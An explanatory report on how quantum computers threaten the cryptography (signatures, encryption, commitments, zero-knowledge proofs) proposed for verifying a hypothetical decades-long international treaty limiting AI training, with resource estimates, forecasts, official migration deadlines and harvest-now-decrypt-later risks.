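# Post-quantum cryptography for AI treaties that must be verified over decades

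## What cryptography does in AI treaty verification, and how long it must last

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and is designed to withstand attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. A quantum computer processes information held in quantum states, and it can solve a few mathematical problems in vastly fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Much of today's secure communication relies on some of those problems being hard to solve. Researchers who study possible treaties limiting artificial intelligence (AI) development propose to verify compliance partly through cryptography. Chips would sign reports of what they ran, states would hand over encrypted records, and mathematical proofs would show that hidden data obey a rule. A verification record is any data that a state signs, encrypts or seals to show whether it kept the treaty. A treaty might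 run for thirty years, and in that time the mathematics protecting its records could fail because of a quantum computer, a better algorithm for ordinary computers, or a discovery that one party keeps secret.

### The treaty and two private ways of checking it

No treaty of this kind exists, but detailed drafts do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. Runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than that of 16 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about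 $500,000 in 2025. Under the draft, the halt on more capable AI would last "potentially decades".

Inspectors with full access to every machine could check most of this. States are unlikely to grant that access, since the same machines hold company code, finished models and perhaps military work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance also makes a state feel less secure. An article in Lawfare describes a cryptographic solution, in which one side runs agreed code on its private data and shows the other side only the result, in a form that proves the right code ran on the right data.

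There are two main ways to do this, and the first relies on the chip. An accelerator (a processor specialised for AI) can hold a secret key and use it to sign a statement, called an attestation, about its identity, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) and the code it is running. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list what hardware might report in this way, including the amount of computation used in training, how the chips were connected and their location. Nvidia already sells part of this technology, a confidential computing feature that isolates a workload from the machine's operator and attests to what is running. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that designers built such features to resist attackers who control the software, and have tended to sacrifice resistance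 to physical attack for speed. A state that owns the data centre can attack its chips physically, so Harack and colleagues combine attestation with inspection and continuous monitoring of the hardware.

In the second way, a state commits to data now and proves something about it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable into and out of a data centre. The taps compute a short fingerprint of each message, and the inspecting side (the Verifier) receives only the fingerprints. Later it picks some at random, and the inspected side (the Prover) must supply the matching messages to a secure checking facility. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96 per cent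 chance of catching one. The Prover has to store the original messages "for as long as the agreement requires", and the fingerprints must stay reliable for just as long. Harack and colleagues place the checking in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. In principle, a purely mathematical proof would remove the need for that data centre, because the Verifier can check some kinds of cryptographic proof without knowing anything about the machine that produced them.

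*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found on-chip verification in four and cryptographic proof of training in four. Neither technique is mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and placed cryptographic proof of training and on-chip metering of computation among the least developed. Its timetable, which draws on earlier work, allows 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips carry the new features. Engineers would therefore choose the cryptographic algorithms for a purpose-built system several years before it covered most of the world's chips.

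### The cryptographic tools

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which only the holder of the right key can turn back. A symmetric cipher, such as the widely used AES, encrypts and decrypts with the same key. Symmetric ciphers are fast, but the two parties must first share a key. Public-key cryptography gives them a way to do this, called key establishment. In the Diffie-Hellman method, each party keeps a private key, publishes a matching public key, and combines its own private key with the other's public key. Both get the same secret number, which an eavesdropper who sees both public keys cannot feasibly compute. Most systems use key establishment once, at the start of a conversation, and encrypt everything afterwards with a symmetric cipher. An attacker who records the conversation and later breaks the key establishment can read all of it, however strong the symmetric cipher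 is.

A digital signature uses the same kind of key pair. The signer computes a short value from the message and the private key. Anyone can check that value against the message and the public key, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Before signing, the software usually shrinks the message with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, 256 bits in the common SHA-256. With a good hash function, nobody can work back from an output to an input that produces it, or find two different inputs with the same output.

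Signatures also protect a chip while it starts. The root of trust, a part of the chip that the manufacturer fixes permanently, checks the signature on the first code to run and refuses code without a valid one. It also anchors the keys the chip uses for attestation, and all later reports depend on those keys staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that an owner who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location. An attacker who could calculate the private key from the public one could do the same without opening the chip.

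A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, and the fingerprints from the network taps are simple commitments. A commitment is "binding" if the Prover cannot later produce different data that match it, and "hiding" if the Verifier cannot learn the data from it. A bare hash is not always hiding, because a Verifier that suspects a record is one of a thousand possible files can hash all thousand and compare the results with the commitment. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the data before hashing and keep that number secret until the record is opened.

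A zero-knowledge proof lets a Prover prove a claim about a committed record without opening the record. Suppose a Prover has committed to the log of a training run, which lists the operations used at each step. It could prove that the total is below 10²⁴ without disclosing the total or any line of the log. Such a proof system needs soundness, meaning that nobody can prove a false statement, and the zero-knowledge property, meaning that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The proof concerns only the committed log. Checking whether the log covers every chip in the building requires taps, meters and inspectors.

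### What Shor's algorithm breaks, and why Grover's does less

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that finds the period of a repeating sequence. The most widely used public-key schemes depend on periods being hard to find. RSA, for instance, is safe only while nobody can split a very large public number into its two secret prime factors, and finding a period makes that possible. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and record the remainders, which run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7², which leaves the remainder 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, and the largest factors they share with 15 are 3 and 5, its two primes. Common RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, for which no known method on an ordinary computer finds the period in any useful time. A quantum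 computer can process a huge range of powers in one combined state and use interference to bring out the period, and the work grows only about as fast as the cube of the number's length.

Diffie-Hellman rests on a related problem, the discrete logarithm, which is to find the secret power to which a known number was raised, given the result. Elliptic-curve schemes use the same problem with points on a curve instead of ordinary numbers. They underlie many of today's shorter keys and signatures. Shor's method solves both versions, so these three families are called "quantum-vulnerable". A quantum computer large enough to break their deployed keys is called cryptographically relevant. Whoever owns one could calculate a private key from the public key, then read what that key protects or sign in the key holder's name.

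Symmetric ciphers and hash functions have, as far as anyone knows, no such hidden period, so an attacker must fall back on search. The best general quantum method is Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, which finds one right answer among *N* candidates in roughly √*N* steps. For AES with a 128-bit key, this cuts about 2¹²⁸ trials to about 2⁶⁴, but the steps must run one after another. At a billion steps a second, each a full run of the cipher on a quantum machine, the search would take some 460 years. Running 10,000 such machines in parallel would shorten it only a hundredfold. With a 256-bit key, the search would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. It has been proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better than Grover's when the problem has no structure to exploit.

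Grover's algorithm likewise reduces the work of finding an input that produces a given SHA-256 output from 2²⁵⁶ trials to 2¹²⁸. Finding two inputs with the same output already takes only 2¹²⁸ trials on ordinary computers. A known quantum method could in theory do this in about 2⁸⁵ steps, but it also needs a memory with about 2⁸⁵ entries. Longer keys and hashes are therefore enough to protect against Grover's algorithm. No practical increase in key length protects RSA or elliptic-curve schemes against Shor's algorithm, so their users have to switch to schemes based on different mathematics.

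### An example treaty from 2029 to 2059

How long each tool must stay secure depends on the treaty. Our example is a hypothetical agreement in force from the start of 2029 to the start of 2059. It covers one million accelerators, about a twentieth of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite as the worldwide total. The parties replace the accelerators every six years, and each accelerator signs one report an hour. Confidential records must stay secret for 25 years after their creation, a period called their secrecy lifetime. Given Ansari's timetable, the first chips would probably have to rely on security features already on the market.

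Over thirty years, the treaty uses five generations of hardware, totaling five million accelerators. Each accelerator signs about 52,600 reports in its service life, which makes about 263 billion signed reports in all. A confidential record from the first day must stay secret until 2054, and one from the last day until 2084, 25 years after the treaty ends.

| Job | Property needed | For how long in the example | Exposed to Shor's algorithm? |
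|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting records | Secrecy | 25 years from creation; until 2084 for the last records | Yes, if RSA, Diffie-Hellman or elliptic curves protect the keys |
| Signing reports | Authenticity: only the named chip could have signed | As long as a report may serve as evidence, so until 2059 at least | Yes, for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures |
| Booting firmware | Authenticity of the code at each start | The chip's six years of service; designers choose the scheme earlier still | Yes, for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures |
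| Committing to data | Binding and hiding | Binding until the last permitted challenge, up to 30 years; hiding for 25 years | Not if the commitment uses only hashes; elliptic-curve commitments can lose their binding |
| Proving compliance | Soundness and zero-knowledge | Soundness while anyone still relies on the proof; zero-knowledge for 25 years | Depends on the proof system |

These lifetimes are inferences from the terms of the example and how each tool works, not from the AI verification studies. Firmware signatures need to stay secure for the shortest time, because breaking one in 2045 does no harm to a chip that started correctly in 2031 and was scrapped in 2035. While a chip is in service, though, a forged firmware signature may do more damage than a forged report, because rogue firmware could produce false reports that the chip then signs with its genuine key.

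### Lost secrecy is final, authenticity is renewable

Suppose a state sends the inspectorate an encrypted training log in 2031 that must stay secret until 2056, and a rival copies the ciphertext in transit. If the sender set up the encryption key with elliptic curves and a cryptographically relevant quantum computer appears in 2045, the rival can read the log eleven years too early. Even if the sender re-encrypts its own archive with a better scheme in 2038, the rival's copy remains vulnerable. Security specialists call this tactic "harvest now, decrypt later". *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a paper on protecting data from brain implants and similar devices, attributes its appeal to the low cost of storage. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) adds that harvesting takes no code-breaking skill, only access to the network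 and space to store the traffic.

A signed report from the same year is in a better position because it can be signed again before its signature scheme fails. Suppose that in 2040 the parties come to expect the scheme to fail. The archive then adds a new, dated signature covering both the report and its old signature, using a scheme that is still secure. If someone disputes the report in 2050, the new signature shows that the old one already existed in 2040, when nobody could have forged it. If the old scheme had been broken in 2038, the 2040 signature would prove only that the file existed in 2040, by which time a forger could have made it.

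The parties have to settle every mechanism that protects secrecy before the first record leaves the facility. This includes encryption, the hiding property of commitments and the zero-knowledge property of proofs, since a rival can store commitments and proofs as easily as ciphertext and attack them later. The parties have more time to settle how they protect authenticity, provided they learn of a weakness before an attacker uses it. However, a state that has found a weakness in secret has good reason not to tell them.

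### What AI verification studies say about broken cryptography

The main studies give quantum attack little prominence. The summary of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent layers of verification and lists selected research problems, including secure chip designs, network taps and tamper-proof enclosures. Scher and Thiergart's executive summary focuses on distributed training, trusted data centres and chips that cannot yet withstand a determined state. Neither summary mentions quantum computers. These priorities are defensible for the first years of a treaty, when a rival would probably find it easier to tamper with a chip than to break its signature scheme, but they are harder to defend for a record that must stay secret until 2084.

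Harack and colleagues expect the cryptographic concepts in their schemes to remain workable in a world with quantum computers, provided that engineers replace individual algorithms. They judge the extra computation minor compared with the scale of the AI systems in question. They also mention "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, and note that quantum-resistant encryption is available but that the most common schemes are not resistant. They seem right about the concepts, since the idea of a signature or a commitment doesn't depend on elliptic curves. But the extra computation is only one of the difficulties with replacing an algorithm. A chip may have its verification key built into the silicon, and a new algorithm can't protect a record that a rival has already copied.

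*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) illustrates the problem of building keys into silicon. It proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each accelerator, all of which stop working unless they regularly receive a fresh signed licence. In the main version, the blocks check elliptic-curve signatures using a public key built into the circuit. Nobody can alter the key after manufacture, which protects against tampering but also prevents repair. Petrie lists quantum computers as a possible means of forging licences, and counts secret knowledge of cryptographic weaknesses among the advantages a hostile state may have. To reduce the risk, Petrie proposes varying the blocks within each chip, with some using quantum-resistant signatures, some using AES with 256-bit keys shared in advance, and ideally some using no cryptography at all.

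In the version without cryptography, each block stores 10,000 secret bits that the licensing authority also knows, and every licence must state 50 of them, which the block picks at random. About a hundred licences over five years reveal at most half the bits. An attacker who has kept every licence must still guess around 25 bits at each attempt. That would take some 33 million attempts, or about a year if the block waits one second between them. Each licence can reveal more of the secret, so the method could suit a chip with a short service life but not a key meant to last for the whole treaty. One reason Petrie gives for the symmetric blocks is that quantum-resistant public-key algorithms are "still undergoing review". The United States had already published its first post-quantum standards, in August 2024, but publication alone does not justify the trust that older schemes have gained by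 withstanding decades of attacks.

Harack and colleagues suggest committing to data with several different hashes, so that a cheat would have to find one substitute file that matches all of them. They restrict this to modern hash functions because a weak one might leak something about the data. Each added hash can make the commitment more binding, but the commitment hides the data only as well as the leakiest hash does.

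Harack and colleagues calculate that if a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of evading one verification mechanism and a 5 per cent chance of evading another, and the two are independent, the chance of evading both is 1 per cent. This calculation does not apply to attested chips and signed network logs if both use the same elliptic-curve signature scheme, because breaking that scheme would defeat both. Of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence depend least on any signature scheme. However, Baker and colleagues regard the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

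## When quantum computers could break today's public-key schemes

No publicly known quantum computer can break an RSA or elliptic-curve key of the size in everyday use. How soon one could depends on how large a machine the attack needs and how quickly engineers can build it. For RSA, the estimated size of the machine has fallen about twentyfold since 2019. The estimates assume the same hardware, so the drop comes from better algorithms and error correction.

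### What an attack needs

A quantum computer stores data in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Physical qubits, which engineers make from superconducting circuits, single atoms or ions, are unreliable, and most estimates assume that about one operation in a thousand fails. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi et al., 2026) estimates that a real attack would need billions of operations without an error, while a machine without error correction can manage only thousands. Error correction spreads one dependable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and continually checks them for errors. The best-studied method, the surface code, needs only a flat grid in which each qubit interacts with its nearest neighbours.

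Researchers count the logical qubits an attack uses and the Toffoli gates it performs. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Shor's algorithm does its arithmetic with these gates, and they account for most of the running time on an error-corrected machine.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) estimates what a quantum computer would need to break RSA-2048, the common form of RSA with a 2,048-bit public number. The attack takes about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, spread over some nine runs of 12 hours each. The machine checks for errors a million times a second, so its logical qubits have nearly 7 × 10¹³ opportunities to fail in one run. For a run to have a 93 per cent chance of finishing without a logical error, the failure rate per opportunity must be no more than one in 10¹⁵. This requires 1,352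 physical qubits for each logical qubit in active use and 430 for each one in dense storage. The total is just under 900,000 physical qubits and five days, which Gidney rounds up to a million qubits and a week.

By the same method, a 4,096-bit key takes only about twice as many logical qubits and six times as many Toffoli gates.

### How the estimates have fallen

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lists earlier estimates of what a quantum computer would need to break RSA-2048. One from 2009 was 6.5 billion physical qubits and 410 days, and one from 2012 was a billion qubits and about a day. Gidney and Ekerå's own design would need 20 million qubits and eight hours. Gidney's 2025 estimate is based on the same grid, error rate and speed.

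Much of the later saving came from a new arithmetic method that Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher published in 2024. Older designs held numbers as long as the key in quantum memory. The new method works with remainders after division by thousands of small primes, one prime at a time, and adds up only the leading digits of the answer. The result is approximate but regular enough to reveal the period. This cut the logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400, but made the computation take longer. Gidney sees no way to save another factor of ten on the same hardware.

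Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography takes a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA, because its keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength against ordinary computers. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, cites a 2017 estimate of about 2,330 logical qubits and more than 100 billion Toffoli gates for a 256-bit curve. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) cut this to 90 million Toffoli gates on a machine with 1,200 logical qubits, or 70 million on one with 1,450. On superconducting hardware like Gidney's, the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and take about 20 minutes. Half the work depends only on the curve, so an attacker could do it in advance and then find the private key for a newly seen public key in 9 to 12 minutes.

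The team, most of whom work at Google, withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers. Instead they published a zero-knowledge proof, the same kind of tool that treaty parties might use to show compliance. It shows that they have a circuit of the stated size, matching a published hash, that correctly performs the main step of the attack on 9,000 test inputs. The secrecy gained little time, because an independent, fully public design with comparable resource requirements for that step followed in June 2026, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open search for versions of the same step that need fewer resources, and Ivezic (2026), in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, reports one that uses 893 logical qubits.

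Other teams estimate that far smaller machines would be enough if they used different hardware. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, consider a machine whose qubits are atoms that lasers can move during the calculation. Any atom can then interact with any other, which allows denser error-correcting codes than the surface code. The machine would be slower, because each round of error correction takes about a millisecond instead of a microsecond. With about 12,000 atoms, breaking a 256-bit curve would take about 264 days. The team also gives a preliminary estimate of 10 days, which assumes 26,000 atoms and a machine that can perform many gates at once.

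Pappalardo and colleagues, most of them at the French company Alice & Bob, use "cat qubits", superconducting circuits that strongly suppress bit-flips, one of the two main kinds of error. Their main design for breaking RSA-2048 has about 23,000 qubits, and each must go about 100 years between bit-flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval is only an hour, the machine needs 45,000 qubits. IonQ, which builds computers from trapped ions, has published an estimate for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve.

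| Estimate | Key attacked | Physical qubits | Run time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid, 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond cycles |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as in 2019 |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Superconducting grid, 0.1% errors |
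| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | About 26,000 | 10 days | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond cycles, many gates at once |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Same as for the curve |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | About 30,000 | 1 hour | Cat qubits with almost no bit-flips |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 23,000 | 3 days | Cat qubits with almost no bit-flips |
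| IonQ | 256-bit curve | 20,000 | Under 26 days | Trapped ions |

Run time would matter a great deal to a treaty, because each run of the attack in its basic form recovers only one key. A fast machine that took 23 minutes per key could recover about 23,000 elliptic-curve keys a year, enough for only a small share of the million accelerators in our example treaty. If each key took ten days, the total would fall to 36 a year, and the machine's owner would probably target the few keys on which many chips depend, such as the key a manufacturer uses to sign firmware for a whole product line.

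### The machines of 2026 and the sceptics' case

*Quantum Horizon* puts the largest processors of mid-2026 at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. It lists the best demonstrations of logical qubits as 48 on a Quantinuum machine and up to 96 on a system from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. Cain and colleagues describe error-corrected operation on up to 500 atoms, and a separate experiment that held 6,100 atoms in place without computing with them. By qubit count alone, the atom-based design is about 20 times the size of the largest processor, and the Google design is more than 400 times its size.

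Sceptics can point out that qubit counts understate how far off a working attack is. In 2024 Google used its 105-qubit Willow chip to store a single logical qubit, which suffered an error about once in 700 cycles. Gidney's design tolerates only one in 10¹⁵. Willow's error rate fell by a factor of about 2.1 with each increase in the size of the error-correcting code. At that pace, reaching Gidney's target would take some 13,000 physical qubits for each active logical qubit, ten times as many as Gidney assumes. An attack also needs low error rates, many qubits, fast control electronics and days of uninterrupted operation in the same machine.

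The lowest qubit counts also depend on the least proven hardware. Babbush and colleagues raise this objection to Pinnacle, a 2026 design that would break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits. Each qubit would need links to ten others, and the design's error-correcting codes still lack efficient decoders, the software that works out which errors have occurred. Babbush and colleagues think a simpler machine with half a million qubits is a more likely way to break elliptic-curve cryptography. Gidney and Ekerå warn that their own figures have large systematic uncertainties and should be used only as a rough guide.

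This is a good argument against expecting a capable machine in the next year or two, but it is much weaker as a forecast for 2040. Error rates in these codes fall exponentially as the code grows, provided the physical qubits are good enough, so modest hardware improvements greatly reduce the number of qubits needed. Estimates of the resources an attack requires have also fallen without any new machine being built. And since Babbush and colleagues now think it prudent to stop publishing the details of better attacks, public estimates may increasingly lag behind the best private ones.

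### Expert forecasts and company targets

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, surveyed 32 specialists in 2024 about a machine that could break RSA-2048 within a day. Their average estimate of the chance that one would exist within ten years was 19 per cent using the low ends of the ranges they chose, and 34 per cent using the high ends. The survey came before all the 2026 estimates, so these figures may now be too low. *ECDSA.Fail* cites a much earlier window, 2027 to 2033, for breaking a full 256-bit curve. Dolev Bluvstein, a leader of the atom-based study, does not expect a fully working system before the end of the decade, according to HuffPost Greece's *Συναγερμός για την ασφάλεια του ίντερνετ*.

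Company targets cluster between 2028 and 2033. *The Quantum Clock Just Jumped Forward*, from the newsletter inbitcoinwetrust, reports that IonQ aims for 20,000 physical and 1,600 logical qubits by 2028, which would match the size of machine in IonQ's own attack estimate. The article expresses doubt that IonQ will meet this target. *Fundamental Physics at the Frontier of Noisy Quantum Computation* (2026) cites Quantinuum's announced goal of a fully fault-tolerant machine by 2030. IBM's 2025 roadmap planned 200 logical qubits for 2029 and 2,000 for 2033. Only the 2033 machine would have enough logical qubits for the Google attack on a 256-bit curve. Roadmaps are partly advertisements, since these firms need investors and customers. Still, only one of several competing designs has to arrive roughly on schedule for a capable machine to exist in the early 2030s.

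### Mosca's inequality and the example treaty

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a test for when to start replacing vulnerable encryption. Let *x* be the number of years a record must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to migrate to new encryption, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some records will become readable too early, because the system keeps producing vulnerable records until migration ends, and the last of them must stay secret for another *x* years.

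In our example treaty, records must stay secret for 25 years. Suppose the first generation of accelerators sets up encryption keys with elliptic curves, and the parties can't change this until they replace the chips at the start of 2035. Counting from the start of 2029, *x* is 25 and *y* is 6, so every record stays safe only if no capable machine exists before 2060. The table shows the result for machines that arrive at the start of 2031, 2036 and 2045. The first date roughly matches the company targets, the second is about ten years away, and the third reflects a more sceptical view.

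| Machine arrives | *z* | Secrecy lost by records from the start of 2029 | Secrecy lost by records from the end of 2034 | New signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2 years | 23 of 25 years | All 25 years | Forgeable for four years before migration ends |
| 2036 | 7 years | 18 of 25 years | 24 of 25 years | Migration ends one year before the machine arrives |
| 2045 | 16 years | 9 of 25 years | 15 of 25 years | Migration ends ten years before the machine arrives |

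The test for new signatures is easier because they have no secrecy to lose. Migration only has to end before the machine arrives, so *y* must be smaller than *z*. If the machine arrives in 2031, the accelerators would still sign about 35 billion reports with a forgeable scheme before they are replaced. If it arrives in 2036, a six-year migration would finish just in time, but a ten-year one would finish three years late. Even if it arrives in 2045, a twenty-year migration would finish four years late.

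If the parties use post-quantum encryption from the first day, no treaty record depends on a quantum-vulnerable scheme and Mosca's inequality no longer applies. The practical deadline is then the start of the treaty, little more than two years after the end of 2026. This also makes the disagreement between forecasts less important. Keeping elliptic-curve encryption would require confidence that no capable quantum computer will exist before 2054 for the first day's records, or before 2084 for the last day's, and none of the forecasts above supports that much confidence.

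### Official phase-out dates

Governments have set their own deadlines, although forecasters still disagree. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal cryptographic standards, published the final version of its transition report, IR 8547. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* explains that owners may keep using "deprecated" schemes at their own risk but may not use "disallowed" ones.

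Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set earlier dates for sensitive federal systems. In memorandum M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget office put key establishment a year ahead of signatures. This makes sense because exposed secrets can't be made secret again, while authenticity can be renewed. The office also told agencies to move device attestation to post-quantum algorithms.

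| Rule or plan | What it covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| NIST IR 8547 | Quantum-vulnerable public-key schemes under NIST standards | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| Executive Order 14412 and memorandum M-26-15 | Sensitive US federal systems first, then the rest; the memorandum excludes national security systems | Key establishment by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031, remaining systems by 2035 |
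| CNSA 2.0, the algorithm suite of the US National Security Agency (NSA), as set out in December 2024 | US national security systems | New purchases from January 2027; equipment without support out by the end of 2030; general use mandatory by the end of 2031 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre, March 2025 | Guidance, mainly for large organisations and critical infrastructure | Plans by 2028, top priorities by 2031, completion by 2035 |
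| EU roadmap, June 2025 | Member states | Start by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, medium-risk uses by the end of 2035 |
| China, February 2025 | A public call for new post-quantum algorithms | No phase-out date in the call |

If China adopts its own algorithms, the parties to a treaty led by the United States and China will have to agree on which set the chips use, or build chips that support both.

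Gidney does not expect a capable machine by 2030, but supports the 2030 and 2035 dates because he thinks security should not depend on slow progress in quantum computing. The dates are ambitious, since NIST says that earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years. At that pace, the present transition would end between 2034 and 2044, counting from August 2024, when NIST published its first post-quantum standards. The official target of 2035 is near the early end of that range, and the 2030 deadline for sensitive systems allows little more than six years. If a capable machine arrived in 2036, a migration that met the 2035 target would already be complete, but one that lasted until 2044 would have eight years left.

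Most of these rules would also come too late for the example treaty. If its accelerators followed only NIST's general schedule, a chip that entered service in 2029 with elliptic-curve key establishment could retire at the start of 2035 without ever using a disallowed scheme, but its last records would need to stay secret until 2060. Of the US rules, only CNSA 2.0 would prevent the purchase of such a chip, and it applies only to national security systems.

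## Encrypted records that a rival can store and read later

In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, the rival at first does little more than copy the ciphertext, store it and wait for a quantum computer that can decrypt it.

### How the attack works

Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, carried out every step of the attack except the quantum computation. One of their targets was TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web connections. A TLS session opens with a handshake in which the two sides perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange with temporary keys. They then derive the symmetric keys for the rest of the session from the resulting shared secret.

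The attacker records the handshake and the ciphertext. Years later, the attacker runs Shor's algorithm on a quantum computer to calculate one of the temporary private keys from its public key. Combining that private key with the other side's public key, as the original computer did, gives the attacker the shared secret, then the symmetric keys and the readable data. In place of a quantum computer, the team used software altered to log the temporary private keys. With one of these keys and the recording, their program recovered the data from the TLS 1.3 session.

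The recording has to be exact, because the software mixes a hash of the whole handshake into the session keys. Storing it is cheap, though. A TLS 1.3 handshake is about 2,200 bytes, and Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite magnetic tape that costs $5.25 per terabyte and lasts more than 50 years. If each of the 263 billion reports in our example treaty is 1,000 bytes long and travels in its own session, all thirty years of reports and handshakes would fit on about $4,400 worth of tape.

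TLS 1.3 has forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a server's permanent key still can't read past sessions. Each session uses new temporary keys, and both computers erase the private ones afterwards. However, a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm can recalculate an erased private key from the public key in the recording. Forward secrecy still slows this attack, because each full handshake requires a separate break. In an older TLS mode without forward secrecy, breaking one RSA key opens every recorded session that used it.

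How much this helps depends on how the data centres group their records. If a million accelerators each started a new session every hour, a quantum computer that recovered 23,000 keys a year would open fewer than three sessions in every million. If 100 data centres each sent their records in one daily session instead, it could open a year's records in about 19 months. Files encrypted directly to an archive's permanent public key have no forward secrecy, so recovering the matching private key opens all of them.

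Exchanging keys more often adds to the attacker's work and requires little extra from the defender. Using SSH, a protocol for remote logins, Blanco-Romero and colleagues spread a five-megabyte transfer over 37 separate key exchanges, which added about 2 per cent to the data. If breaking each key took an hour, the attacker would need 37 hours instead of one to read the whole transfer. This would usefully hinder bulk decryption, but the delay is very small for a record that must stay secret for 25 years.

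Re-encrypting an archive does not protect the copies a rival already has, and the owner may never find out whether such copies exist. In December 2026 the NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Outsiders can hardly check this claim, since a passive tap on a fibre-optic cable raises no alarm and leaves no trace.

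### How a treaty makes the attack easier

A spy normally has to get access to encrypted traffic before storing it, either by tapping a cable or through a cooperative network company. Blanco-Romero and colleagues leave this expense out of their cost model because it varies so much. A treaty could remove it by making the rival a lawful recipient. A state might hand over encrypted records as a sealed declaration and open parts of it on request. Or the parties might share an archive, with a neutral inspectorate holding the keys and each side holding a full copy so that nobody can alter the files.

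Some proposed checks would produce very sensitive files that a rival could archive. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that save snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to external storage. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Scher and Thiergart also describe operators sending the complete record of a training run to a data centre both sides trust. Baker and colleagues mention system software that signs a log of a cluster's data so that the Verifier can check it later.

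A rival could also pick out the most valuable treaty records, because they would probably carry labels giving the date, the site and the type of data. An eavesdropper on the internet has to guess which sessions are worth storing, and later which are worth hours of quantum computing. Treaty records would be signed too, and a signature is evidence that a record is genuine, so a decrypted record would be better intelligence than most stolen documents.

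*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* describes a similar problem with blockchains, which are shared ledgers that every participant can copy. It cites a 2025 Federal Reserve analysis to explain that encrypted transactions on a permanent public ledger stay vulnerable even if the ledger later moves to better algorithms. A shared treaty archive would have the same weakness, although far fewer parties would hold copies.

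### How long each record stays damaging

AI secrets would lose their value more slowly under a treaty that halts the AI race than in an open race. If AI keeps advancing, a model from 2029 may be obsolete by 2032, and few governments would spend scarce quantum computing time on it in 2036. The objection that old AI secrets quickly lose their value is therefore reasonable for an open race, but weaker under such a treaty.

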